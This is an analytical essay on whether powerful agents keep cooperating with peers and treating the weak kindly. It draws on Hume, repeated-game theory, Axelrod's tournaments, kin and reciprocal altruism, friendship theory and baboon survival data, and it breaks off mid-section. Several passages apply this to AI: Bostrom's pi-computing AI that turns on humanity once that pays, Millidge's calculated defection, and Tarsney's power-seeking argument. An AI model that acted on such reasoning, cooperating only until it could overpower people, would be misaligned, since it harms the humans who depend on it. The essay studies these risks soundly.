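# Whether cooperation, friendship and kindness to the weak would last among powerful agents

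## What does the question mean?

Moral philosophers have long asked whether powerful agents would go on cooperating, keeping friends and treating the weak kindly, and economists, biologists and AI researchers now work on the question too. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak in body and mind to resist, or to make anyone feel their resentment, however badly they are provoked. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind people to give such creatures "gentle usage", but that people would not owe them justice. The creatures would have no rights or property, would hold their possessions by permission, and would have to hand over whatever their masters wanted.

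Hume used "justice" to mean chiefly the rules of property and promises, and he held that these rules exist only because they are useful. If everyone had unlimited food and comfort, he argued, nobody would need to settle what belongs to whom. In a shipwreck or a starving city, people seize what keeps them alive, and Hume does not blame them. The rules lapse in both situations because they have stopped being useful. Hume wrote that society "supposes a degree of equality", and he thought the rules would lapse for the powerless creatures too, because the strong would suffer no inconvenience from ignoring them.

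Hume then turned to real cases. He thought humans plainly stand in this position toward animals. Europeans, he said, had imagined themselves in the same position toward the peoples they colonised, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So Hume claimed that the strong owe the weak gentle treatment, without claiming that they reliably give it. He added that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women could commonly "break the confederacy" of the men.

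These cases raise three questions: whether the strong cooperate with each other, whether they deal with the weak because they benefit from it, and whether they care about the weak at all. An answer to one does not settle the others. In Hume's last example, for instance, the men cooperate quite well with each other to keep women subordinate.

### The terms

*Cooperation* is giving something up or taking a risk for a joint benefit, whatever the motive. Two neighbours who split the price of a fence are cooperating, since each could have waited for the other to pay. *Friendship* is a lasting bond in which each side values the other's good for its own sake, without weighing gains and losses at each exchange. Someone who sits with an old friend in hospital, with no idea whose turn it is to do a favour, is acting out of friendship. *Kindness to the weak* is using some of one's time or resources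 to serve the wants of agents that can neither return the favour nor retaliate, as when a walker stops to lift a snail off the path.

*Power* is how well an agent can get what it wants without others' consent, including by force. A father has power over his toddler because he can pick him up and carry him out of a shop. *Leverage* is whatever an agent can withhold from another, or do to it, as a way of bargaining. The toddler has a little leverage because he can scream. An *outside option* is what an agent gets if the cooperation ends. An employee with another job offer has a good one. Hume's creatures have neither power nor leverage, so no one takes their actions into account.

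### Three reasons for one friendly act

Philosophers call a thing *instrumental* when somebody wants it as a means to something else, and *intrinsic* when somebody wants it for itself. For friendly behaviour, it helps to add habit as a case between the two.

Suppose a woman drives her neighbour, a retired mechanic, to a clinic every Thursday, and he keeps her car running. Then his hands fail, and he will never repair a car again. Nobody else knows about the drives, so her reputation is not at stake. Does she keep driving him?

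- If she values his good for itself, she drives him. The repairs were welcome but they were never the reason. She might still stop one day, if the trips came to cost more than she is willing to give up for him.
- If she drives out of a habit that she learned because favours usually paid, she also drives him, at least for now, because she never asks herself whether it is worth it. The habit may last for years. But nothing renews it any more, and a long enough run of unreturned favours may teach her a different one.
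- If she works out afresh each week whether the trip pays, she stays at home. In fact she may have stopped some weeks earlier, when she first noticed his hands shaking.

While the mechanic could still work, her Thursdays would have looked the same under all three assumptions. A long record of good conduct is therefore weak evidence about motive if the conduct benefited the agent all along. The same problem arises with AI. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that commentators on recent incidents have often failed to distinguish AI agents that value other agents' success for its own sake from agents that have a reason to coordinate as a means to something else, and that the public evidence would make the two hard to tell apart.

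Much of human decency is habit, according to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who spoke about it in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. In his account, rules such as "thou shalt not steal" roughly summarize a strategic fact, which is that people who steal tend to suffer for it. People follow the rules because they cannot work out every case. An agent with far more computing power might not need them, and could replace values with an "endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect", though he adds that the answer may turn out to be "never". Still, if he is right, decent people are dependable partly because they are bad at spotting when breaking a rule would benefit them.

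This account explains how values arose, but people may now hold them for other reasons. Affection may have spread among our ancestors because it was useful to them, yet a person who feels it can want her friend's good for its own sake. An agent can even acquire such a motive deliberately. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. He also describes an agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it. Such an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake, and let others verify the change.

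### Stronger than anybody, stronger than everybody

Arguments about powerful agents often skip Millidge's distinction between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". Suppose there are six children in a playground and their strengths simply add up. The strongest child has a strength of 10 and the other five have 4 each. She can beat any one or two of them, but three together have 12, so she has to care what the others think of her. If her strength were 21, even all five together, at 20, could not stop her. A *singleton* is an agent stronger than all others combined. Bostrom describes it as a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition, able to settle global policy by itself.

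A group's strength depends partly on whether its members stay united. Five children who distrust each other are five separate opponents. Hume makes the same point about women when he says that men had enough force to dominate them when united, but could not stay united. A group that does hold together can be as overwhelming to outsiders as a singleton, even though no member dominates the rest. Human beings have this kind of power over Hume's creatures. With AI systems, even the number of agents is uncertain, since Millidge expects that they may be able to copy themselves or merge.

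### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually start studying cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two strangers agree to swap goods by post, once. Each must choose whether to *cooperate* (send the goods) or *defect* (send an empty box) without knowing the other's choice. The table lists both payoffs, with the first player's first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
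| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player sends the goods, the first player earns 5 by sending an empty box and 3 by sending a full one. If the second player cheats, the first earns 1 by sending an empty box and nothing by sending a full one. The first player does better by cheating in both cases. The second player can reason the same way, so both cheat and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each.

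Mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here, because either player could switch to defection and go from 3 to 5. An equilibrium need not be good or fair, and the players need not like it.

The payoffs above apply when neither player cares what happens to the other. Suppose instead that each player adds a fraction *w* of the other's payoff to their own. Against an honest partner, honesty is then worth 3 + 3*w* and cheating is worth 5, so honesty is better when *w* is above two thirds. Against a cheat, honesty is worth 5*w* and cheating 1 + *w*, so honesty is better when *w* is above one quarter. Above two thirds, honesty is therefore better whatever the other player does, and there is no dilemma.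 Hume considered the extreme case, in which everyone cares as much about his fellows' interests as his own (*w* = 1), and concluded that such people would need neither property nor promises, since a friend needs no contract to do what he already wants to do. But two thirds is a lot to expect between strangers, and a player who gives a stranger's gains half the weight of her own will still cheat an honest one.

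Repetition is the other way to sustain cooperation, because a player who expects to meet the same partner again has something to lose by cheating. How much she has to lose depends on her *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 to her now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. An agent's discount factor is higher if she is more patient or more confident that there will be a next round.

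Each player in the table can hurt the other, but Hume's creatures lack that ability, so the table doesn't apply to them. An honest player who meets a cheat gets 0, and two players who cheat each other get 1 each. These payoffs are low only because the other side could withhold its goods. If the strong player can simply take the goods, the weak player's choice changes nothing, however many times the game is repeated. Any reason for the strong player to hold back would have to come from its own feelings or from a third party.

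### Does almost every goal call for cooperation?

One might hope to settle the matter without knowing anything about what powerful agents want. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to own racehorses both have a use for money. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, defines a convergent instrumental value as one whose attainment would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He lists five candidates:

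- staying in existence
- keeping one's present goals unchanged
- improving one's own thinking
- better technology
- more resources

Cooperation is not on the list.

Many later writers fold most of these into a single item, power, and philosophers have disputed whether power qualifies. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) gives a precise version of the claim that it does. He considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes (strictly, of probability distributions over outcomes). He tries four definitions of "wider" and proves that, on three of them, such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

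He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent is choosing between two offers. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one half and leaves each of the others at one sixth. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster takes the first offer, which guarantees that it will be satisfied. An agent that wants only one outcome takes the second, which raises its chance from one third to one half. Nobody can say which offer an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and may be rather uninformative about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky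 and no agent can have all of it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection: these arguments assume that an agent maximises one overriding goal, but evolved agents such as humans have no such goal, and a truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible. This objection seems to me to hold only up to a point, because an agent with many goals would still have a use for resources in pursuing each of them.

 

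An agent with forty goals has forty uses for resources, so having many goals doesn't remove its reason to acquire them. But having many goals does affect how much the agent will sacrifice for any one of them, and whether other agents' welfare might be among them.

Millidge argues that cooperation belongs on the list because working together usually produces more than fighting does, so even a wholly selfish agent that cares only about reproducing has reason to cooperate. Some pairs of goals leave little room for this. In his example, an AI obsessed with paperclips and another obsessed with staplers would have much less to trade than two people who each want many things. But most goals are easier to achieve with help, so cooperation fits well with the first half of Bostrom's definition, which concerns usefulness for a wide range of goals.

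Cooperation is useful in a narrower range of situations than resources are. Even an agent alone in the universe could use resources, but cooperation helps only while others have something to offer or withhold. Bostrom warns that the presence of other powerful agents complicates his list of convergent means in ways nobody fully understands. Cooperation is therefore a convergent means among agents with leverage over each other, but it becomes less so as one of them nears absolute power, where Tarsney's argument is strongest.

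Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It may work peacefully alongside people as long as that yields the most digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Its goal and intelligence would be the same as before, and the only change would be that it had a better alternative to cooperating.

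## Why does cooperation pay between equals?

Suppose the two strangers who swap goods by post now do so every month, with the same payoffs each time. These are the temptation *T* = 5 for cheating an honest partner, the reward *R* = 3 for an honest swap, the punishment *P* = 1 when both cheat, and the "sucker's payoff" *S* = 0 for the honest partner of a cheat. Each stranger sends her goods every month until she receives an empty box, and from then on she sends only empty boxes. Game theorists call this rule *grim trigger*. The mathematician John Nash described it in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). He was commenting on an experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row.

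Let δ be the discount factor. A player who stays honest for ever earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats today earns 5 now and 1 in every later month, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ and this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

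A player who cheats gets an extra 2 this month and 2 less in every month after it. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14, so the player stays honest. With a discount factor of 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the player cheats.

The threat is believable because once both players expect empty boxes, neither gains by being the only honest one. But after a breakdown, both would be better off if they agreed to start afresh, and a player who expects this has less reason to stay honest.

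If a player cares about next month as much as this one but thinks her partner has an even chance of moving away each month, her discount factor is 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. The Encyclopedia's entry mentions that people have used the chance of meeting again to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers tip better in restaurants near home.

The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. If they know the swaps end in December, December is a one-off game and both cheat. In November neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month back to January. Hume described a version of this with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual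 confidence and security".

In long games with a known end, real people mostly cooperate about as much as in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that cooperating like this can be rational if a player thinks there is some chance that the other simply returns whatever treatment he gets.

### Cooperation is only one of the equilibria

Permanent cheating is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the players are, and there are infinitely many others between it and permanent cooperation. By the *folk theorem*, patient enough players can sustain almost any feasible pattern of average payoffs, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold him to, which is 1 in this game.

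Some of these patterns are lopsided. Say Bob sends his goods every month and Ann sends hers only every other month, and each stops for good if the other departs from this. Ann averages 4 a month and Bob 1.5. Bob has a poor deal, but it is better than the 1 he would get if the trade collapsed, and with a discount factor of 0.9 neither of them gains by breaking the pattern. So the folk theorem shows that patient equals can cooperate, but not that they will or that the terms will be fair.

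People can fail to cooperate even when nobody is tempted to cheat, because each may doubt that the other will cooperate. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium even if they play only once, because neither gains by leaving. But hunting hares is also an equilibrium, and a hunter should join the stag hunt only if he thinks the chance that his partner will turn up is at least three quarters.

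### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many equilibria, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a contest to see which rules would do well. In his first tournament, 14 programs played matches of a fixed number of rounds against each other, against copies of themselves and against a program that moved at random. The winner was *tit for tat*, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. The eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

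Tit for tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs. The entrants had seen the results of the first. Each pair of programs played five games, which ranged from 63 to 308 rounds and averaged 151. The entrants did not know the lengths in advance.

Tit for tat won overall without outscoring any opponent in a match. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) explains that it defects only after its opponent does, so the best it can do in a match is draw. Its total was high because it earned 3 points a round with cooperative partners, while programs that tried to exploit others often ended up in mutual defection. Axelrod credited its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives at once, and is easy for opponents to understand.

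Later work has made tit for tat look less special. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Borufsen's program could have won the original tournament. The field also suited tit for tat, because the programs cooperated on 75% of their moves and many entrants had designed theirs to get along with rules like it.

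Knight and colleagues then added the old programs to a modern library, for a total of 272 competitors. Borufsen's program did best of the originals, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had been trained by machine learning. These leaders cooperated closely with each other but not with low-ranking opponents, and they seem to have succeeded partly by exploiting those opponents. The low-ranking programs were weak only in the sense that they played badly, since they could still defect. Even so, this is a case of the strong cooperating with each other while exploiting the weak.

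Another anniversary contest, in 2004, drew 233 entries. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) records that a Southampton University team won and that critics thought its method broke the spirit of the game, because the prisoners are not supposed to communicate. No strategy is best against every set of opponents. Always defecting is the best reply to opponents who ignore past moves, while always cooperating is a best reply to grim trigger.

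### What mistakes change

A more basic problem with tit for tat is that people make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Bob both play it, and in March Ann's parcel gets lost. Bob treats this as an empty box and sends an empty one in April, while Ann copies what Bob did in March and sends a full one. In May Ann sends the empty box and Bob the full one, and they keep alternating until another accident interrupts the sequence. If such accidents keep happening, even rarely, the long-run average payoff falls from 3 a round to 2.25, the same as if both players had tossed coins.

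One remedy is *generous tit for tat*, which sometimes cooperates even after a defection. Too little forgiveness leaves the feuds running, and too much invites exploitation. Per Molander calculated how far a player can safely go: the probability of forgiving should be the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 these are one third and one half, so the player should forgive one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25%, which does not match the formula it prints.)

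In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which high-scoring rules multiplied and low-scoring ones died out. Each player's move depended only on the partner's last move, with occasional mistakes. Most populations ended up always defecting. But if a rule close to tit for tat was present at the start, it could survive in small numbers until the defectors had few others left to exploit, and then spread. Generous tit for tat then replaced it, because players lost little by forgiving once few defectors were left.

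In 1993 they let players react to their own last move as well, and a different rule usually won. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. Two players who use it recover quickly from a mistake. If Ann cheats by accident, she earns 5 and cheats again, while Bob earns 0 and switches to cheating. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. Steady cooperation emerged in 90% of the simulations, and rules close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those.

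If Ann cheats by mistake against somebody who never retaliates, she earns 5, counts it as a success and goes on cheating. A player using tit for tat would return to cooperating at once. So the rule that did most to sustain cooperation in these simulations also leads players to exploit anyone who can't or won't retaliate.

These results depend on the set-up. Bruce Linster ran simulations with a small set of simple rules, played without mistakes, and grim trigger usually grew to more than half the population.

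### Five ways for cooperation to evolve

Natural selection can produce cooperation even among agents that don't calculate its benefits. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies the standard biological explanations of cooperation to tumour cells, which don't plan. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, used a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. Each player gets *b* − *c* if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. In each of his five mechanisms, cooperation can evolve if the ratio of benefit to cost is high enough.

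| Mechanism | Condition | What the letters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* | *r*: relatedness of helper and recipient |
| Direct reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | *w*: probability of another round with the same partner |
| Indirect reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* | *q*: probability of knowing the other's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k*: average number of neighbours |
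| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: maximum group size; *m*: number of groups |

**Kin selection.** Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, says kin selection favors helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the recipient's benefit and *c* is the helper's loss. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness as the probability that a gene sampled from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. J. B. S. Haldane therefore joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, though at those numbers the benefit only equals the loss. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on shared genes by helping their queen. The recipient doesn't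 have to do anything in return, so a gene for feeding one's own infant can spread, but the rule gives no reason to feed a stranger's infant.

**Direct reciprocity.** Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that selection could also favour helping a non-relative who later helps in return. With Nowak's payoffs, where the giver loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, the grim-trigger threshold (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) becomes *c*/*b*, so Nowak's rule is the same as the one for the monthly swaps. If the giver loses 1 by sharing a meal and a hungry neighbour gains 4, sharing can benefit the giver as long as the chance of another meeting is above one quarter. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* reports signs of such exchange among reindeer that nurse each other's calves, and also of a looser rule, under which an animal that has received help from anyone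 becomes more likely to help others.

**Indirect reciprocity.** Two people who will never meet again can still cooperate if others will hear how they behaved. Suppose that people refuse to help anyone they know to be selfish, and that each has a chance *q* of knowing. A selfish person then gets (1 − *q*)*b* on average, while a helpful person gets *b* − *c*, so helping is better when *q* is above *c*/*b*. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, confirm that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff matrix, with reputation taking the place of another meeting.

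People also need to agree on what earns a good reputation. If refusing to help a thief made someone look mean, people would avoid punishing thieves. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) reports simulations in which the norm that evolved solves this problem by giving a good reputation to those who help the good or refuse the bad, and a bad one to those who do the opposite. However, in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018), players who relied on their own experience outcompeted those who relied on reputation, unless their memory was limited or flawed. Among the rules based on reputation, those that used information from mutual acquaintances did best.

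**Network reciprocity.** If individuals interact only with their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and help mostly each other. A cooperator bears the cost of helping each neighbour, so the benefit *b* must be more than *k* times the cost *c*, where *k* is the number of neighbours. In *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner’s dilemma*, cooperators took over in 54.8% of the runs in which neighbours could be active at different times and *b*/*c* was at most four, the nominal number of neighbours. This is consistent with the rule because individuals in these runs met fewer than four neighbours at once, and *k* counts only the neighbours met at once.

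**Group selection.** Defectors do better than cooperators in the same group, but groups with many cooperators can grow faster than other groups. In Nowak's model, a group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears. With ten groups of up to ten members, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit to the recipient is more than twice the cost to the helper. This mechanism favours helping fellow members because groups with fewer helpers die out, but it gives no reason to be kind to outsiders.

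### Leaving a bad partner

In Nowak's simplified game, players cannot leave their partners. When players can leave, *partner choice* gives them another way to punish a cheat, which is to find someone else. This can be gentler than grim trigger, in which the injured player never cooperates with the cheat again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which leaves a player better off than mutual defection but worse off than mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, since either player would rather opt out. Cooperators can invade a population of players who opt out, because they do better with each other than alone. But cooperation isn't stable either, because defectors can then invade the cooperators, which makes opting out attractive again.

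Whether the freedom to leave keeps a partner honest depends on what a cheat can expect afterwards. Suppose Ann cheats once, Bob leaves her, and from then on she earns an outside option *O* each month. By the same algebra as for grim trigger, she stays honest if δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *O*). If her outside option is 1, the threshold is 0.5, as before. If it is 2, the threshold rises to two thirds. If she can find a new honest partner at once and earn 3, the threshold is 1, and no δ below 1 will keep her honest, because she can cheat Bob, move on to Carol and cheat her too.

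Partner choice deters cheating only if a cheat who loses a good partner can't easily replace him. Replacing him may be hard because good partners are scarce, trust takes years to build, or word of the cheating gets around. When partners can leave more easily, honest agents are less likely to be stuck with a cheat, but a cheat whom nobody knows can also more easily move on to new partners.

### What the accounts share

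Kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection can work without anyone remembering anything, because they direct help mostly to relatives, neighbours or fellow members. The accounts that rest on incentives are the repeated game, direct and indirect reciprocity, and partner choice. They share five conditions:

- **Gains from joint action.** Cooperation has to produce more than the parties would get without it, or there is nothing to lose when it ends.
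- **Repeated contact.** The same partners must expect to meet again, or at least to meet others who have heard about them, with no last round in sight.
- **Memory.** Somebody must remember who cheated, either the victim or the people the victim talks to.
- **Detectable defection.** Partners must be able to tell cheating from honesty, and preferably from bad luck. If they notice only half of all empty boxes, a cheat can expect more free gains before the punishment starts, so the players must be more patient than the formulas above suggest.
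- **Partners who can hurt or leave each other.** A cheat must end up worse off than an honest player. If only one partner can be hurt, only that one has this reason to stay honest.

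## What does friendship add to exchange?

Exchange works only if a partner who receives help today will be able to give some later. In the earlier example of the hungry neighbour, sharing a meal is in the giver's interest if the chance of another meeting is above one quarter. Suppose the neighbour is hungry because he has broken his leg. He needs the meal more than before, but he has only a one in five chance of living through the winter, so sharing with him is no longer in the giver's interest.

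In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) named this problem after the complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. A banker considers whether a borrower is honest, whether he will be able to repay, and whether the money would earn more elsewhere. An injured hunter may be as honest as ever and still be a bad risk.

Some kinds of trouble don't make a person a worse investment. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes little effort and restores him completely, so he may be a better investment than somebody safe on the bank, who would value the same effort less. Nursing a man through months of dangerous illness takes far more effort and may fail. Illness, injury and bad luck in foraging were common among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that attracting help at such times may have mattered far more to them than small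 gains from trading favours in good times. If so, natural selection would have strongly favoured any trait that made others stay and help.

### Becoming hard to replace

Their answer is that it helps to have something to offer that others can't easily get elsewhere. Suppose two of Ann's friends are in danger, and she would lose 4 by rescuing either. Zoe gives her meat worth 10 over the coming years, but if Zoe died, other hunters would give Ann meat worth 9. Yusuf's help is worth 6, and nobody could replace it because he is the only person in the camp who speaks the neighbours' dialect. Ann would therefore lose 1 if Zoe died and 6 if Yusuf died. Only Yusuf's death would be a bigger loss than the rescue, so she rescues him and abandons Zoe, even though Zoe had been giving her more.

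People who evolved under this pressure should want others to value them as individuals. They should work at skills that those around them lack, look for groups where those skills are scarce, and resent a newcomer with the same talents. Tooby and Cosmides thought everyday life was full of such behaviour, though they knew of no experiments on these particular traits.

They also point out that nobody can be in two places at once, so each person has room for only a few close friends. A good candidate might be someone who understands you easily, someone who wants the same things and so improves your surroundings while improving his own, or someone who would find you hard to replace. Because you can have so few close friends, losing one to somebody else can harm you more than being cheated. That risk is a reason to be good company all the time, whether or not he owes you anything.

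This kind of regard can reinforce itself. If Bob would take great risks to keep Ann alive, Ann has a stake in Bob's survival. Once Bob notices this, he has a larger stake in Ann's. Tooby and Cosmides call this *runaway friendship* and think it could start from a slight liking or even an oath, provided each can tell that the other's regard is real.

True friends are hard to tell from fair-weather friends while things go well, because both behave in much the same way. The best evidence is who helps when helping requires a large sacrifice, but people sensibly avoid the disasters that would provide that evidence. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this is why people in safe modern societies can have many warm acquaintances and still feel lonely.

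The argument explains why people stay loyal during a friend's crisis better than why they stay loyal afterwards. Tooby and Cosmides themselves count permanent disability among the ways a helper loses her investment. The retired mechanic whose hands have failed for good may have been irreplaceable when he could repair cars, but by this reasoning his neighbour should now stop driving him to the clinic, unless she values him for something else.

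### Allies in a quarrel

Friends are also useful in disputes, provided they take your side. Suppose Ann quarrels with Carol, and Bob is friends with both. However generous Bob has been to Ann, he is no use to her in this quarrel if he likes Carol better. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship*, propose that friendship evolved partly to assemble support groups before conflicts begin. They used game theory to identify three tactics that would help, which are ranking your friends, hiding the ranking, and basing each friend's rank on how highly he ranks you. Hiding the ranking helps because a friend who learned that he came eighth might look for a better ally.

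To test the last tactic, DeScioli and Kurzban asked people to rank their ten closest friends. In all three studies, people ranked a friend higher when they believed that friend ranked them highly too. The relationship remained strong after controls for similarity, familiarity and the benefits the friend provided. Kurzban told the *Los Angeles Times* that "it's not what you can do for me, it's how much you like me" (Roan 2009, *You saw it on 'Survivor'*).

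The studies measured where people thought they ranked with their friends, and people may assume that those they like best like them best in return. The finding doesn't favour the alliance hypothesis over the banker's paradox, because Tooby and Cosmides would also expect people to prefer friends who find them hard to replace. The accounts differ over whether friends are for support in quarrels, as the alliance hypothesis holds, or for help in a crisis. On both accounts, people have good reason to care about a friend's feelings as well as his favours, because his feelings are a guide to what he will do when helping requires a sacrifice.

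### Do sociable animals live longer?

If close bonds protect an animal in hard times, well-connected animals should live longer or raise more young. Much of the evidence comes from wild baboons in the Amboseli basin in Kenya, where researchers have followed known individuals since 1971. In *Social Bonds of Female Baboons Enhance Infant Survival*, Silk, Alberts and Altmann (2003) used 16 years of records on 108 females. They scored each female on how often she groomed other adults, how often others groomed her, and how often she had company within five metres. The more sociable females' infants were more likely to survive their first year, even after the researchers allowed for the mothers' rank.

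That result now looks much weaker. Creighton, Lerch and colleagues, including Silk, showed in *Reevaluating the relationship between female sociality and infant survival in wild baboons* (2025) that the causation could run the other way. Female baboons are attracted to young infants and groom the infants' mothers, so a mother may have more company because her infant is alive. The team repeated the 2003 analysis with 22 more years of data and 295 females, and found an effect less than a third of the original size. When they left out the periods in which a mother had an infant under a year old, the effect shrank by another two thirds, and they could no longer distinguish it from chance.

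The evidence on the adults' own survival is better. In *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues (2020) analysed 35 years of Amboseli data on 265 females and 277 males, and measured each animal's bonds with its top three grooming partners. Among females, bonds with other females that were one standard deviation stronger went with a 37% lower risk of dying at any given age. The figure was 31% for females' bonds with males and 28% for males' bonds with females. *Strong and Consistent Social Bonds Enhance the Longevity of Female Baboons* describes a similar pattern among female chacma baboons, a different species. According to Calamia, in *Female Baboons Find a Secret to Longevity*, that study followed 44 females in a game reserve in Botswana. Creighton and colleagues note that the link between a female's bonds and her own survival persists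 after allowing for how much of her time she spends with a young infant.

These studies are observational, and a healthy baboon may find it easier to keep up its friendships. Bonds can also have drawbacks. *Stronger social bonds do not always predict greater longevity* reports that female blue monkeys with strong bonds survived better in some circumstances, but worse when their partners changed from year to year. This is roughly what one would expect if a bond takes effort to build and brings benefits only later.

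Lasting bonds between baboons also involve exchange. *Social influences on survival and reproduction*, a review of the Amboseli research, reports that female primates tend to groom most often the group mates that groom them most. So the baboon data support the idea that lasting bonds are useful, but they can't show whether a baboon values its partner's good for its own sake.

### The envelope game

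Human friends often refuse to keep track of favors. They are hurt when a friend repays a kindness at once, and they think less of a colleague who asks how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, built a game to explain this reaction.

Each round has four steps:

1. Ann receives a sealed envelope. Inside is a number, which is what she would gain this round by letting Bob down. It is usually low and occasionally high.
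2. Ann decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Bob, who has seen both what she did and whether she looked, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

Here is an example with numbers that fit their assumptions. Ann earns 3 in each round in which she cooperates. Defecting earns her 5 in four rounds out of five and 30 in the other, so the average temptation is 10. Bob gains 3 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she defects. The chance of another round is 0.8, so an unbroken relationship lasts five rounds on average and is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to Ann.

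Bob would be better off alone than with a partner who is loyal only when loyalty requires little sacrifice. With such a partner, he would gain 3 in four rounds out of five and lose 20 in the other, an average loss of 1.6 a round.

Suppose first that Bob doesn't mind Ann looking, and leaves only if she defects. She opens the envelope and usually finds a 5. Staying loyal is worth 15, so she cooperates. One day she finds a 30, takes it, and loses Bob. He can predict this, so her cooperation when the envelope held a 5 gives him no reason to trust her.

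Now suppose that Bob leaves if Ann looks in the envelope. Once she looks, she has lost him, so she may as well take what is inside, which is 10 on average. Defecting without looking is also worth 10 on average. Cooperating without looking is worth 15, so she leaves the envelope sealed, and Bob can rely on her even in the round when it contains 30. Because she doesn't look, Ann can only weigh the relationship against the average temptation, and the relationship is worth more to her.

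In general, cooperation depends on not looking when

average temptation ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*) < largest temptation

where *a* is what Ann earns by cooperating in one round. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of another round.

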